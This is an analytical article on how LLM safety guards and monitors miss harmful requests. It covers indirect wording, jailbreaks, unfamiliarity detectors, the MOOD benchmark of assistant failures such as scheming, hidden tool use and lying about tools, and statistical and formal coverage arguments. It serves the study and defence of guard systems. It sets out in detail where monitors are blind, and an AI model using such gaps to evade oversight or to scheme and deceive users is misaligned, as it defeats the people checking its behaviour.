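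Closer scores don't always mean matching labels, either. Before training, Llama Guard 3 gave one hostile reply about the Mexican flag a score of 0.21 and its pirate version 0.85. After training, the scores were 0.56 and 0.44, which narrowed the gap from 0.64 to 0.12. The two versions still got different labels, and the guard now passed the original reply, which it had previously flagged.

### Does variety itself generalise?

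A guard trained on enough kinds of harm may begin to recognise new ones. Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*. Their benchmark, MOOD, trains guards on deliberately narrow data and tests them on seven kinds of failure left out of that data, including jailbreaks, insecure code, extreme flattery, scheming and two ways of deceiving users about software tools. Most of these failures concern the assistant's behaviour rather than the user's request, so the results apply only indirectly to guards that read queries.

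The team added some of the seven test sets to the training data and measured recall on the others. A gain in such a test has two possible causes. The guard may have learned something general from the added variety, or one added set may simply resemble the test set, as the two kinds of tool deception resemble each other. To separate the two, the researchers compared two quantities for each test set *i*. The first comes from guards that each had one extra set in training:

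$$U_i=P_{x\sim D_i}\big(\exists\,j\neq i:\ S^{j}(x)>t^{j}\big)$$

This "union" is the share of failures in set *i* that at least one of the six guards catches, where *S*ʲ is the guard whose extra training set was *j* and *t*ʲ is its threshold. The second is the recall of a single "all-but-one" guard, whose training data included all six other sets together:

$$R_i=P_{x\sim D_i}\big(S^{-i}(x)>t^{-i}\big)$$

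Similarity between sets helps both. If *R* is much larger than *U*, the combination has taught the guard something that no single set did.

Suppose two guards, each trained on a different extra set, each catch 30 of 100 scheming conversations, and 10 of these are the same. Together they catch 50. A single guard trained on both sets would have to catch more than 50, say 75, to show a gain from combining them.

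The all-but-one guards did much better than the union on hidden tool use and scheming, and about as well on most of the other sets. Feng and colleagues conclude that variety helps with some unfamiliar failures but that developers should not rely on it alone.

The test may slightly understate the benefit of varied training data. Each guard in the union has its own 1% false-positive rate, so six together could flag up to 6% of safe conversations, while the all-but-one guard flags only 1%. A tie at those rates could therefore hide a modest benefit. Even so, if variety reliably taught guards a general notion of harm, it should produce clear gains on more than a couple of the seven sets.

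### Guards that reason before the verdict

Another approach is to have the guard reason about a written policy to reach its verdict. In Karne's tests, gpt-oss-safeguard, which works this way, was the guard least weakened by indirect wording. The exact policy seems to matter less. When Karne replaced a policy based on Llama Guard's categories with one based on WildGuard's, the guard let through 172 of the 344 requests that Gemma answered only when they were worded more softly, up from 153. Repeat runs with the same policy can differ by about half as much as this increase.

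Islam, Alam and Surdeanu (2026), in *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails*, trained a smaller reasoning guard, ARBITER, on top of the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. It works in four steps:

1. Write the best case that the prompt is harmless, in up to 24 tokens.
2. Write the best case that it is harmful, also in up to 24 tokens.
3. Compare the two in up to 40 tokens and pick a winner.
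4. Give the label and, if it is "unsafe", the words in the prompt that justify it.

Islam and colleagues also had to adjust the training loss. Ordinary fine-tuning averages the error over all output tokens, so a one-word label after 88 tokens of reasoning would carry about 1% of the weight. They instead average the error within each part of the output, then add those averages using fixed weights. The label has a weight of 1.0 out of a total of 2.9, or about a third, and the reasoning has a weight of 0.1.

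They trained separate copies on three datasets and tested each copy on the other two. The table compares ARBITER's F1 scores with those of two simpler versions built on the same model, using one training run each:

| Trained on | Tested on | No reasoning, ordinary loss | Two-sided reasoning, ordinary loss | ARBITER |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Aegis 2.0 | WildGuardMix | 82.8 | 81.6 | 84.4 |
| Aegis 2.0 | ToxicChat | 71.5 | 68.6 | 71.9 |
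| WildGuardMix | Aegis 2.0 | 81.7 | 80.3 | 81.9 |
| WildGuardMix | ToxicChat | 71.9 | 49.9 | 68.8 |
| ToxicChat | Aegis 2.0 | 73.7 | 71.6 | 80.1 |
| ToxicChat | WildGuardMix | 70.3 | 76.0 | 73.9 |

In five of these six settings, ARBITER scored higher than the other published guards trained on the same data. Its advantage over its own version without reasoning is less impressive. It led by under two points in three settings and by about four and six points in two others, and it scored lower in the sixth. A version trained to reason with the ordinary loss did worse than the one without reasoning in five of the six. Islam and colleagues did not try the new loss without reasoning, so it isn't clear how much the reasoning itself contributes.

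Error rates also remained high on some unfamiliar data. The copy trained on WildGuardMix flagged 38% of the harmless prompts in Aegis 2.0, and the copy trained on ToxicChat missed 36% of the harmful ones in WildGuardMix. Classifying each prompt took 0.66 seconds with reasoning, ten times as long as without it. The written reasoning is also not a fully reliable account of the verdict, because in a human review of 200 cases, the comparison in step 3 pointed to a different label from the final one about 15% of the time.

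### Explaining the whole text

Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Reconstructed*, changed the training task itself. Instead of predicting a label from the text, their LLaDA-Guard asks which label makes the text easier to predict. It is a masked diffusion model, a language model that learns to fill in hidden words using the words on both sides. The guard hides some of the prompt's tokens, fills them in once under the label "unsafe" and once under "safe", and compares the results:

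$$s(x)=\log p(x\mid\text{unsafe})-\log p(x\mid\text{safe})$$

A positive score means "unsafe". Because the score adds up evidence from the whole text, the other words can outweigh one alarming word. Suppose the word "kill" in a ten-word programming question adds 3.0 to the score, while the other nine words each subtract 0.4. The total is 3.0 − 3.6 = −0.6, which corresponds to a 35% probability of harm, so the guard passes the question.

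Lek and colleagues trained the guard on 40,000 examples from WildGuardMix and Aegis 2.0, compared with Qwen3Guard's 1.19 million. These are averages over six benchmarks that they kept out of training, three with prompts and three with replies, plus a separate test on harmless prompts that sound harmful:

| Guard | F1 | Area under precision-recall curve | Alarming but harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
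| LLaDA-Guard | 84.9 | 92.7 | 12% |
| WildGuard | 84.8 | 92.7 | 23% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 82.8 | 94.1 | 20% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 78.1 | 87.3 | 5% |

LLaDA-Guard detects harm about as well as the best ordinary guards and raises fewer false alarms than the two that come closest to it in detection. Its probabilities are also better calibrated, with an average error of 8.8 percentage points against 13.8 for Qwen3Guard. The guards differ in underlying model and training data as well as objective, so the table can't show how much the objective contributes.

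The new objective still requires balanced data. If indirect wording appears only in harmful training examples, the label "unsafe" will make indirect wording easier to predict, and the score will rise for harmless indirect questions too. None of the benchmarks in the table varies explicitness while keeping the request the same, so LLaDA-Guard's performance on Karne's ladders is unknown.

Activation probes have a similar limit. Kramár and colleagues designed new probes for Gemini that handled long inputs, but the probes also needed more varied training data to generalise broadly to other changes in production, such as multi-turn conversations and jailbreaks.

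## Flagging queries because they are unfamiliar

A guard will eventually receive a kind of harmful query that no one thought to include in its training data, however varied that data is. Feng and colleagues found that more varied training data helped with only some unfamiliar failures, so they also tried unfamiliarity detectors. These need no examples of the new harm because they measure how much a query resembles the training data, not whether it is harmful.

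### Perplexity and Mahalanobis distance

The perplexity filters that catch gibberish attack strings use a general language model. Feng and colleagues instead fine-tune a language model on the safe conversations in the guard's training data and score each conversation by that model's perplexity. A fluent conversation can then score high if it is unlike those safe conversations.

Perplexity depends on the average of −log *p* over all tokens, so a short anomaly can go undetected in a long conversation. Suppose an ordinary token has a −log *p* of 2. A conversation of 200 ordinary tokens then has a perplexity of *e*² ≈ 7.4. If 10 of the tokens are very strange, with a value of 8 each, the average rises to 2.3 and the perplexity to about 10. If half of the tokens are mildly unusual, with a value of 4 each, the average is 3 and the perplexity is about 20. Consistent with this, Feng and colleagues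 found that perplexity helped with extreme flattery, where many words are unusual, but not with false reports about a software tool, where only a few are.

The Mahalanobis distance uses a model's activations. The team fits a multivariate Gaussian, a bell curve in many dimensions, to the activations of the safe training conversations. It has mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, and the distance is

$$D(x)=\sqrt{(h(x)-\mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(h(x)-\mu)}$$

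where *h*(*x*) holds the activations for the new conversation. The covariance matrix records how much each activation varies and which ones vary together. A deviation therefore counts as large only if safe conversations rarely deviate in that direction.

For a two-dimensional example, take two activations that average 0 and usually rise and fall together:

$$\mu=\begin{pmatrix}0\\0\end{pmatrix},\qquad \Sigma=\begin{pmatrix}5&4\\4&5\end{pmatrix},\qquad D(a,b)=\sqrt{\frac{5a^2-8ab+5b^2}{9}}$$

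The points (3, 3) and (3, −3) are both 4.24 from the mean in ordinary distance. But the Mahalanobis distance is √2 ≈ 1.41 for (3, 3) and √18 ≈ 4.24 for (3, −3). The second distance is three times as large because it is unusual for one activation to be high while the other is low.

### What the detectors add to a guard

Developers usually train guards on a vast range of examples, so it is hard to find a harm that is new to an existing guard. For MOOD, Feng and colleagues therefore trained their own guards on 85,164 labelled conversations that left out seven kinds of failure. A language-model judge then checked the training conversations for stray examples. It flagged under 3% of them for each of six kinds and 7.8% for the seventh, and the team attributes most of these matches to mistakes by the judge.

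The team combines the guard's score with the detector's in a weighted sum:

$$S_{\text{combined}}(x)=S_{\text{guard}}(x)+\lambda\,S_{\text{unfamiliar}}(x)$$

Suppose λ is 0.1 and the threshold is 5. A conversation with a guard score of −3 and a Mahalanobis distance of 60 scores −3 + 0.1 × 60 = 3 and passes. If the distance were 90, it would score 6 and the system would flag it. Feng and colleagues chose the largest λ that did not lower recall on familiar unsafe conversations. They did not use the seven new kinds of failure to set λ, because the system would then have been tuned on the failures meant to be new to it.

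These are the recall figures for guards built on Gemma 2 9B, with a false-positive rate of 1% on familiar safe conversations:

| Test set | Guard alone | With perplexity | With Mahalanobis | With both |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Familiar unsafe conversations | 90.8% | 91.1% | 91.3% | 91.1% |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 61.1% | 64.7% | 70.0% |
| Lying about failed or missing tools | 0.6% | 0.1% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
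| Hidden use of tools | 2.8% | 0.1% | 8.5% | 2.2% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.1% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 45.7% | 47.7% | 51.4% |
| Extreme flattery | 49.9% | 58.6% | 53.8% | 59.9% |
| Controlling the user | 82.7% | 88.1% | 87.8% | 89.7% |
| Average of all eight | 38.8% | 43.1% | 44.8% | 45.7% |

The published average includes the familiar conversations. Over the seven new kinds alone, recall rises from 31.3% to 39.2%.

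Most of MOOD concerns the assistant's behaviour, so the jailbreak row matters most for guards that read queries. That row shows a large gain, from 46.3% to 70.0%, but the jailbreaks tend to be visibly odd. MOOD's rules for checking this set describe encoded messages, harmful questions surrounded by irrelevant material, and requests set in a make-believe world. Three of the test sets stay near zero with every combination.

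A looser threshold would also give the guard about the same average gain. At a false-positive rate of 2%, the guard alone averages 44.1%, close to the 45.7% it reaches with both detectors at 1%. At 0.5%, the detectors together add less than two points. The Mahalanobis detector looks better at 2%, where it raises the average to 56.3%.

Results on other models were mostly similar. Using both detectors added between five and eight points on five of the six models, but only 0.4 points on Gemma 2 27B. The team suspects that its training settings for Gemma were unsuitable. A 1.5-billion-parameter guard with both detectors averaged 36.7%, slightly more than a 32-billion-parameter guard alone.

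### The cost for harmless but unusual queries

The 1% false-positive rate covers only conversations that resemble the training data. To see what happens elsewhere, Feng and colleagues machine-translated 500 safe conversations into Swahili:

| Method | Harmless Swahili conversations flagged |
|---|---:|
| Guard alone | 0.0% |
| With perplexity | 10.9% |
| With Mahalanobis | 98.4% |
| With both | 97.8% |
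| With Mahalanobis, after adding 20 Swahili examples | 7.6% |

If 2% of a system's harmless traffic were in Swahili, the Mahalanobis detector's overall false-positive rate would rise from 1% to about 3%. Adding 20 safe Swahili conversations to its training data removed most of the false positives on Swahili without lowering average recall on the misaligned test sets. But the false-positive rate on Swahili was still 7.6%, well above the intended 1%, and this fix only works for groups of users the developer has noticed. Hundreds of groups could need it, including some defined by a profession or hobby, which are much harder to spot than a language.

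MOOD has no harmful Swahili conversations, so the guard's 0.0% could mean either that it handles Swahili well or that it passes nearly everything in Swahili. The 20 added examples might also make harmful Swahili queries look familiar.

### Why an indirect request can look familiar

Feng and colleagues made a two-dimensional plot of activations from a guard built on Qwen2.5 32B to see where the Mahalanobis detector helps. Conversations like those in the training data, both safe and unsafe, lay mostly along one line, which the team calls the safe-unsafe axis. Flattering and controlling replies also lay along it, although the guard had never trained on them, and the detector raised recall on these two sets by a small proportion. Insecure code and deception about tools lay far from the line. Recall on those sets rose by a much larger proportion, but it started near zero. For insecure code, it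 rose from 0% to 3.2%.

A fluent indirect request may well lie along the same line, because its grammar and subject are ordinary and softer wording probably moves it from the unsafe end towards the safe end. Softening the request would then make it look more familiar, just as moving from (3, 3) to (1, 1) in the two-dimensional example lowers the distance from 1.41 to 0.47.

Karne's measurements fit this idea. Requests that Gemma answered had an average harm reading only 1.2 to 1.5 standard deviations above that of harmless prompts, whether the wording was indirect, direct or blunt. A threshold of 1.1 would flag 10% of harmless prompts and still miss half of the indirect requests that Gemma answered. However, this reading covers only one direction in the activations. The requests could be unusual in other directions, which a Mahalanobis distance would also cover. Neither Karne nor Feng and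 colleagues tested an unfamiliarity detector on requests that differed only in explicitness.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) objects more generally that such detectors measure whether an input produces unusual features inside a model, not whether it comes from a new distribution. If the features don't separate new inputs from familiar ones, no threshold can fix the resulting errors. Discussing their own plots, Feng and colleagues similarly note that a model's activations can lose distinctions that didn't matter in training. A guard that never had to tell flattery from ordinary politeness may represent the two similarly.

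### Modelling only safe use

Some researchers drop the guard altogether and model only safe queries. Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026), in *Trust The Typical*, introduced a detector called T3 that trains on about 40,000 safe prompts and no harmful ones. The question, as Ganguly and colleagues put it, is whether a prompt still looks like "typical safe usage". T3 works as follows:

1. Turn every prompt into three embeddings, using three different embedding models.
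2. Around each safe prompt, draw a ball just large enough to reach its *k* nearest safe neighbours. Around each prompt under test, draw a ball that reaches its *k* nearest neighbours among the other prompts under test.
3. For each embedding, record four numbers: whether the tested prompt is inside any safe prompt's ball, how many of those balls it is inside, what share of the safe prompts are inside its own ball, and whether there are any at all.
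4. Learn what these twelve numbers usually look like for safe prompts, and flag any prompt whose numbers are unusual.

In a one-dimensional example of the first two numbers, three safe prompts are at 0, 1 and 2, and *k* is 2. Their balls then have radii of 2, 1 and 2. A new prompt at 1.5 is inside all three balls, so it looks typical, while one at 10 is inside none.

The table shows results for one version of T3. The last column is the share of safe prompts that T3 flags when its threshold is low enough to catch 95% of the harmful ones:

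| Harmful test set | AUROC | Safe prompts flagged |
|---|---:|---:|
| OffensEval (offensive social-media posts) | 0.994 | 2.0% |
| Violations of coding policies | 0.995 | 1.0% |
| AdvBench | 0.958 | 17.3% |
| JailbreakBench | 0.862 | 45.4% |
| HarmBench | 0.810 | 58.5% |
| BeaverTails | 0.608 | 87.6% |
| XSTest | 0.580 | 87.6% |

T3 is excellent on the first two sets but poor on harmful requests that resemble ordinary chatbot queries. On HarmBench, a small version of Llama Guard 3 flagged only 36% of safe prompts while catching the same share of harmful ones as T3.

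Even the excellent results are hard to interpret. The safe prompts in these tests come from collections of instructions to AI assistants, while the harmful ones come from the benchmark being tested. T3 could therefore score well on OffensEval by distinguishing social-media posts from instructions, without detecting whether a post is offensive. Testing it on harmless posts from the same source would show whether T3 is doing this, but these tests don't include any. Fomin's collection of datasets has the same problem, because the source of a sample often reveals its label.

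T3's success also depends partly on the other prompts in the test. Similar harmful prompts are one another's neighbours, so the ball around each is small and contains few safe prompts. A lone harmful query in mixed traffic would have a larger ball and look more typical. When Ganguly and colleagues removed the two numbers that depend on other tested prompts, the share of safe prompts flagged rose from 0.1–1.6% to 21–35% on four test sets.

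T3's results on HILL are evidence against the idea that indirect requests look familiar. HILL is an attack method that rewrites harmful commands as innocent-sounding questions from someone who wants to learn. T3 detected these questions with an AUROC of 0.98 and flagged only 4.4% of safe prompts at 95% recall. Ganguly and colleagues attribute this to well-chosen safe training data. The HILL questions may also share a recognisable template. Testing T3 on harmless questions in the same style would help distinguish between these explanations.

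T3 failed when the safe examples contained toxic language. On pairs of preferred and rejected replies from a well-known dataset, where both often contain profanity, no method, including T3, did much better than chance. T3 did better on OR-Bench, where it flagged 22% to 25% of alarming but harmless prompts at 95% recall. But it had been trained for this test on 3,500 of OR-Bench's own safe prompts, so the result doesn't show how it treats unfamiliar harmless prompts.

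Labels for harm are still valuable when they are available. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (Chen, Kur and colleagues, 2026) compared several detectors on six models. The Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.91, while a linear probe trained on unsafe examples scored 0.97 to 0.99. The paper also introduced two detectors that group safe prompts into clusters and compare a new prompt with the nearest cluster, using only a small set of features. The simpler one scored 0.76 to 0.94, slightly better than the Mahalanobis distance on five of the six models but well below the probe on all six.

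### Rewriting the query first

Another approach is to turn an unfamiliar query into a familiar one before judging it. *The Structural Safety Generalization Problem* (Broomfield, Gibbs and colleagues, 2025) describes one version, called a structure-rewriting guardrail. A model rewrites the input as a plain English instruction that states its core intent, and the protected model then receives the rewrite. If the protected model refuses, the user gets the refusal. Otherwise, it answers the original input.

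The team tested this on GPT-4o with two attacks that had worked well against it, both of which spread a harmful request over several images. The comparison is with NeMo Guardrails, a widely used system from Nvidia:

| System | Attack success rate | Harmless inputs refused |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o alone | 44% | 13% |
| With NeMo Guardrails | 7% | 42% |
| With structure rewriting | 6% | 17% |

Rewriting queries stopped about as many attacks as NeMo and caused far fewer refusals of harmless inputs. It is slower than a small guard because each harmless query needs a rewrite and a trial answer before the real answer.

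The team did not try rewriting on indirectly worded text. In principle it could help, since the rewriter has to state the aim that an indirect request only implies. Qwen3Guard flagged more than twice as many of Karne's direct requests as indirect ones, so a perfect rewriter could more than double its recall on the indirect ones. But almost all of Karne's rewriting turned openly worded requests into indirect ones. Recovering a hidden aim is harder than hiding it, and a rewriter that is too quick to infer one would make innocent questions look harmful. A cautious rewriter might keep the soft wording.

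### What to do with a flagged query

How much harm a false flag does depends on what the system does next. Blocking flagged queries would have cut off nearly every Swahili speaker in the MOOD test. Human review is less harsh, but if a service receives a million queries a day and flags 1%, reviewers who spend two minutes on each flagged query need about 330 hours a day. Feng and colleagues suggest adding the harmless flagged queries to the detector's training data, so that similar queries stop looking unfamiliar.

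A system can also pass the query to a less capable model. Let *p*, *H* and *B* again be the share of malicious senders, the harm at stake with each of them and the benefit to each honest one. If the weaker model's answer keeps a share *b* of the benefit and a share *h* of the harm, handing the query over is better than answering it normally when

$$p\,(1-h)\,H>(1-p)\,(1-b)\,B$$

If *H* is 100 times *B*, and the weaker model keeps 90% of the benefit and 20% of the harm, handing a query over is worthwhile when more than about 0.12% of its senders are malicious, whereas blocking it requires about 1%. With these values, a question that five in 1,000 senders ask with bad intent should go to the weaker model, even though blocking it would do more harm than good. Handing over therefore suits unfamiliar queries, most of which are harmless. But if the weaker model gives the same harmful help, *h*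 is 1 and handing over does not reduce the harm.

Anthropic adopted this response when it launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. When classifiers flag a request related to cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation (copying a model's abilities by training on its answers), Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead and the system tells the user. These classifiers look for possible misuse, not unfamiliarity. In Anthropic's early data, fewer than 5% of sessions involved a hand-over. The company also began keeping all traffic on its most capable models for 30 days, partly to find new attacks, including those spread over many requests, and to identify false positives.

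Even this milder response annoyed some customers. At launch, Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that the system might initially block some benign requests. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that by September the company had loosened the safeguards, and some users saw roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session. The founder of a company that routes requests between AI models told Axios that the company's users had wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions.

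## What the misses imply for safety that relies on coverage

No unfamiliarity detector yet catches new harms reliably without also flagging many unusual but harmless queries, so the case for trusting a guard usually comes back to its data. A coverage-based approach claims that the training and test data contain something close to every harmful request that will occur. Developers rarely write this argument out, but it needs four premises:

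1. Developers can list the kinds of harm that matter.
2. The training data contain examples close to every way of asking for them.
3. The guard generalises correctly between those examples.
4. The tests sample the requests that will occur in use.

If all four hold, high recall in testing means high recall in deployment. Natural misses undermine every one of them:

| Premise | What breaks it | Example |
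|---|---|---|
| Developers can list the harms | A field or policy that nobody included | Azure's filter caught none of the harmful finance requests that Kang and colleagues tested |
| The data are close to every phrasing | An unfamiliar framing | Qwen3Guard's recall fell from about 91% on public prompts to 30% on Young's new ones |
| The guard generalises between examples | Indirect wording of a familiar request | WildGuard flagged 99% of Karne's blunt requests and 54% of the indirect ones |
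| The tests sample real use | Test data from the same sources as the training data | Fomin's probe had an AUROC of 0.996 in cross-validation and 0.912 on held-out datasets |

When a guard misses an indirect request, it is sometimes unclear which premise has failed. The request may be far from the training data, or close to examples that the guard learned from badly. Liu's study of PIGuard is clearer, because that detector had trained on the exact words of some attacks and still missed about half of them in a new format. The argument does not apply when the harm is in an attached data file or spread over several innocent queries, because no collection of similar texts will reveal it.

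Natural misses occur without anyone searching for the guard's weaknesses, and their number grows with the number of people using the service. A developer who admits that optimised attack strings defeat the guard therefore can't still claim that it protects ordinary traffic.

### Misses and false alarms in a day's traffic

Let *N* be the number of queries, *q* the share that are harmful, *m* the guard's miss rate and α its false-positive rate. The expected numbers are

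$$\text{misses}=N\,q\,m,\qquad \text{false alarms}=N\,(1-q)\,\alpha$$

Suppose a service receives a million queries a day and 0.1% of them are harmful. With Karne's figures for WildGuard at a 1% false-positive rate, the results depend heavily on how people word the 1,000 harmful requests:

| Wording of all harmful requests | Missed | Missed, and answered by Gemma | Correct flags | False alarms |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
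| Blunt | 10 | 5 | 990 | 9,990 |
| Direct | 120 | 30 | 880 | 9,990 |
| Indirect | 460 | 280 | 540 | 9,990 |

The "answered" column is too high for people who ask only once, because Karne's count allowed eight attempts.

An operator who watches only the flags would hardly notice the difference between the first row and the last. Total flags fall by 4%, from 10,980 to 10,530, while misses rise from 10 to 460.

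Real traffic mixes blunt and indirect requests. If 80% of the harmful requests are blunt and 20% are indirect, the guard misses about 100, and 92 of those are indirect. A test with only blunt requests would have predicted 10 misses.

The share of queries that are harmful is just as uncertain. If it matched the roughly 7% that Artificial Analysis gives for ToxicChat, 70,000 of every million queries would be harmful. If all of those were indirect, the guard would miss 32,200 of them and raise 9,300 false alarms. ToxicChat's prompts came from a public demo, which may attract more people testing its limits than an office assistant does, so each operator needs its own estimate.

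### A test with no failures

Suppose a guard catches every harmful request in a test. If its true miss rate is *p* and the *n* requests are independent, the chance of seeing no misses is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the largest miss rate that remains plausible at 95% confidence:

$$p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

By the rule of three, a perfect score on 300 requests is compatible with a miss rate of 1%, which would mean ten misses a day in the example above. The guard would need a perfect score on about 3,000 requests to support a claim of no more than one miss a day.

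One of the classifiers in *Beyond Red-Teaming* (Kezins, Ekka and colleagues, 2026), trained from Llama 3.1 8B, caught all 100 harmful prompts in a test at a threshold of 0.80. By the rule of three, it could still miss up to 3% of such prompts. When the team ran it on 10,000 harmful prompts from the same collection, the lowest score was 0.003, which the classifier would miss at that threshold.

The rule works for any count of zero, including zero catches. *What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes* (2026) tested guards on instructions to robots at three levels. WildGuard flagged none of the 51 instructions at two of the levels and 98% at the third. The paper notes that a monitor with no flags out of 51 could have a true flag rate of up to 7%. (The rule of three gives 6%, because it uses a one-sided limit.)

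The calculation assumes that the test requests are independent random draws from the requests the guard will receive. If the developer chooses the test requests instead, the result applies only to the kinds of requests chosen. A perfect score on 3,000 blunt requests puts an upper limit of 0.1% on the miss rate for blunt requests, but the same guard could still miss 46% of indirect ones. Similarly, a thousand rewordings of one request provide a lot of information about that request but count as only one sample of subject matter.

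### Estimating how many kinds are still unseen

No one can list the kinds of harmful request missing from a dataset, but researchers can sometimes estimate how common they are. The Good–Turing estimate does this by counting the kinds that appear exactly once. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) dates it to 1953 and mentions applications including language modelling and ecology, where the unseen kinds are species.

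If $N_1$ of *N* sampled requests are the only one of their kind, the estimate is

$$\hat M=\frac{N_1}{N}$$

Here *M* is the missing mass, which *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) defines as the total probability of everything absent from the sample. The count of single appearances matters because a request removed from the sample is new to the rest only if its kind appeared once. Removing each request in turn gives $N_1/N$ as the share that would have been new.

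Suppose reviewers sort 10,000 harmful requests into kinds and find 200 that appear once. The estimate is 2%, so about one harmful request in 50 will be of a kind that the sample lacks. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives a guarantee for the error. With probability at least 1 − γ,

$$|M-\hat M|\le\frac{1}{N}+2.42\sqrt{\frac{\ln(4/\gamma)}{N}}$$

With 10,000 requests, the margin at 95% confidence is about 5 percentage points, so the true figure could be anywhere from 0% to 7%. A million requests would narrow the margin to half a percentage point.

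An unseen kind is not always a miss, because the guard may generalise to it. If it misses 60% of unseen kinds and 1% of familiar ones, a missing mass of 2% gives an overall miss rate of

$$0.02\times0.60+0.98\times0.01\approx2.2\%$$

More than half of the misses then come from the 2% of requests that are new in kind.

The estimate again assumes independent draws from one unchanging distribution. A benchmark with 50 prompts in each of 20 categories has no category that appears only once, so the formula gives zero no matter how many categories its designers left out. Samples of flagged traffic have a similar flaw because they exclude the requests that the guard missed. The estimate also depends on what reviewers count as a kind. It approaches 100% if they treat every wording as a different kind, since nearly every kind then appears once, and approaches zero if they sort only by broad subject.

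### A bound for data that have shifted

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A Theory of Learning from Different Domains*, asked how much a classifier's error can grow when it moves from one distribution to another. For a classifier *h*, a source distribution *S* where its error is known and a target *T* where it will be used, their bound is

$$\varepsilon_T(h)\le\varepsilon_S(h)+\tfrac12 d(S,T)+\lambda$$

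The first term on the right is the error on the source. The last, λ, is the smallest combined error that any single classifier of the same type could achieve on the two distributions. It is large if they follow conflicting labelling rules. The middle term measures how differently the two distributions look to classifiers of that type:

$$\tfrac12 d(S,T)=\sup_{h,h'}\big|P_S(h\ne h')-P_T(h\ne h')\big|$$

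This term is the largest change between *S* and *T* in how often any two classifiers disagree. If the source error is 2%, this term is 30% and λ is 5%, the target error is at most 37%.

A developer can estimate the distance without any labels by training a classifier to tell the two sets of text apart. If the classifier's error rate is *e*, half the distance is roughly 1 − 2*e*. An error rate of 10% gives about 80%, which is so large that the bound guarantees almost nothing.

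Rare harm causes a further difficulty. If 0.1% of traffic is harmful, a guard that flags nothing has an error of only 0.1%, so a bound on overall error says little about recall. The developer could apply the bound to harmful requests alone. The term λ then disappears, because a classifier that flags everything makes no mistakes on them, and

$$m_T\le m_S+\tfrac12 d(S,T)$$

where *m* is the miss rate. WildGuard missed 1% of Karne's blunt requests and 46% of the indirect ones, so half the distance between those two sets must be at least 45 points. However, estimating the distance for a live service now requires a fair sample of the harmful requests that people actually send, which neither flagged traffic nor a hand-picked test set can provide.

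### Formal guarantees over regions of activations

Another way to avoid sampling is to prove that a guard flags everything in a defined region. Kezins and colleagues trained three toxic-text classifiers, built on BERT, GPT-2 and Llama 3.1 8B, and tried to prove this for each.

Nobody knows how to define a useful neighbourhood of a sentence, so the team worked with the activations just before the classifier's final step. They ran 10,000 harmful prompts through each model and enclosed the resulting points in a hyperrectangle, a box with many dimensions. The final step multiplies each activation by a weight, adds the results and a constant *b*, and converts the sum into a score between 0 and 1. The lowest sum anywhere in the box is therefore easy to compute:

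$$z_{\min}=\sum_i\min(w_i l_i,\;w_i u_i)+b$$

Here *l* and *u* are the box's lower and upper limits in each dimension. If the score for this worst point exceeds the threshold, the proof covers the whole box.

Suppose three harmful prompts have activations (1, 0), (2, 2) and (3, 4), and the classifier has weights of 2 and −1 and *b* = 0. Each prompt has a weighted sum of 2 and a score of 0.88, so a threshold of 0.5 flags all three. But a box around them also contains the corner (1, 4), where the sum is −2 and the score is 0.12, so the proof fails for the box. Kezins and colleagues reduce this problem by rotating the box to fit the data. The three points here lie on a line, so the rotated box shrinks to a segment of that line, where every point scores 0.88, and the proof succeeds.

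With the real classifiers, every configuration failed, whether it used one large box or several smaller ones around clusters of prompts, and at both thresholds tested.

A failing point may not correspond to any text. Each text produces one point, and a box in thousands of dimensions has vast areas that no text may reach. The team can't convert a failing point back into a prompt to check. They did find real misses among the prompts used to build the boxes, where the lowest scores were 0.070 for BERT, 0.002 for GPT-2 and 0.003 for Llama, all well below the thresholds. The single large box contains these prompts, so it had to fail. That result is correct, but running the classifier on the 10,000 prompts would have revealed the same weakness. The smaller boxes may leave out such prompts, so their failures could come from points that no text produces.

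The team also fitted bell curves to the harmful activations and calculated what share of the modelled harm each classifier would flag. These estimates differ considerably from the classifiers' recall on 100 real prompts at the same threshold:

| Classifier | Share of modelled harm flagged | Recall on 100 real prompts |
|---|---:|---:|
| BERT | 55% | 86% |
| GPT-2 | 90% | 85% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 80% | 100% |

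For Llama, the curves put a fifth of the modelled harm where the classifier would miss it, but the classifier missed none of the 100 prompts. Chance could explain only about three percentage points of that 20-point gap. Much of the modelled harm in the missed region seems to lie where real prompts from this collection rarely do. One likely reason is that the Llama curves ignore how activations vary together.

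Even a successful proof would have depended on coverage, and the large box for Llama contained only 23% of the harmful prompts that the team held back. Coverage was low partly because the box has 4,096 dimensions. If the dimensions were independent, a new prompt would fall within the range of 9,900 earlier prompts in every dimension only about 44% of the time. Kezins and colleagues acknowledge that a category of harm missing from their prompts has no box and therefore no guarantee.

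### The case for coverage in a narrow field

Coverage is far more plausible when the list of harms is short. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, trained guards to block help with chemical weapons. They began with a "constitution", a set of rules that lists forbidden content and permitted content such as school chemistry. They then used language models to generate requests and replies for each rule, and translated and paraphrased these or applied known jailbreak methods to them.

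The process addresses each premise of the coverage argument. The rules list the harms, the rewriting varies the phrasing, and the permitted examples teach the guards what not to block. The team tested the guards on 5,681 held-out jailbreak attempts that used methods absent from the rewriting. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 14% of these attempts on its own and over 95% with the guards. The guards increased refusals on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and computation by 23.7%.

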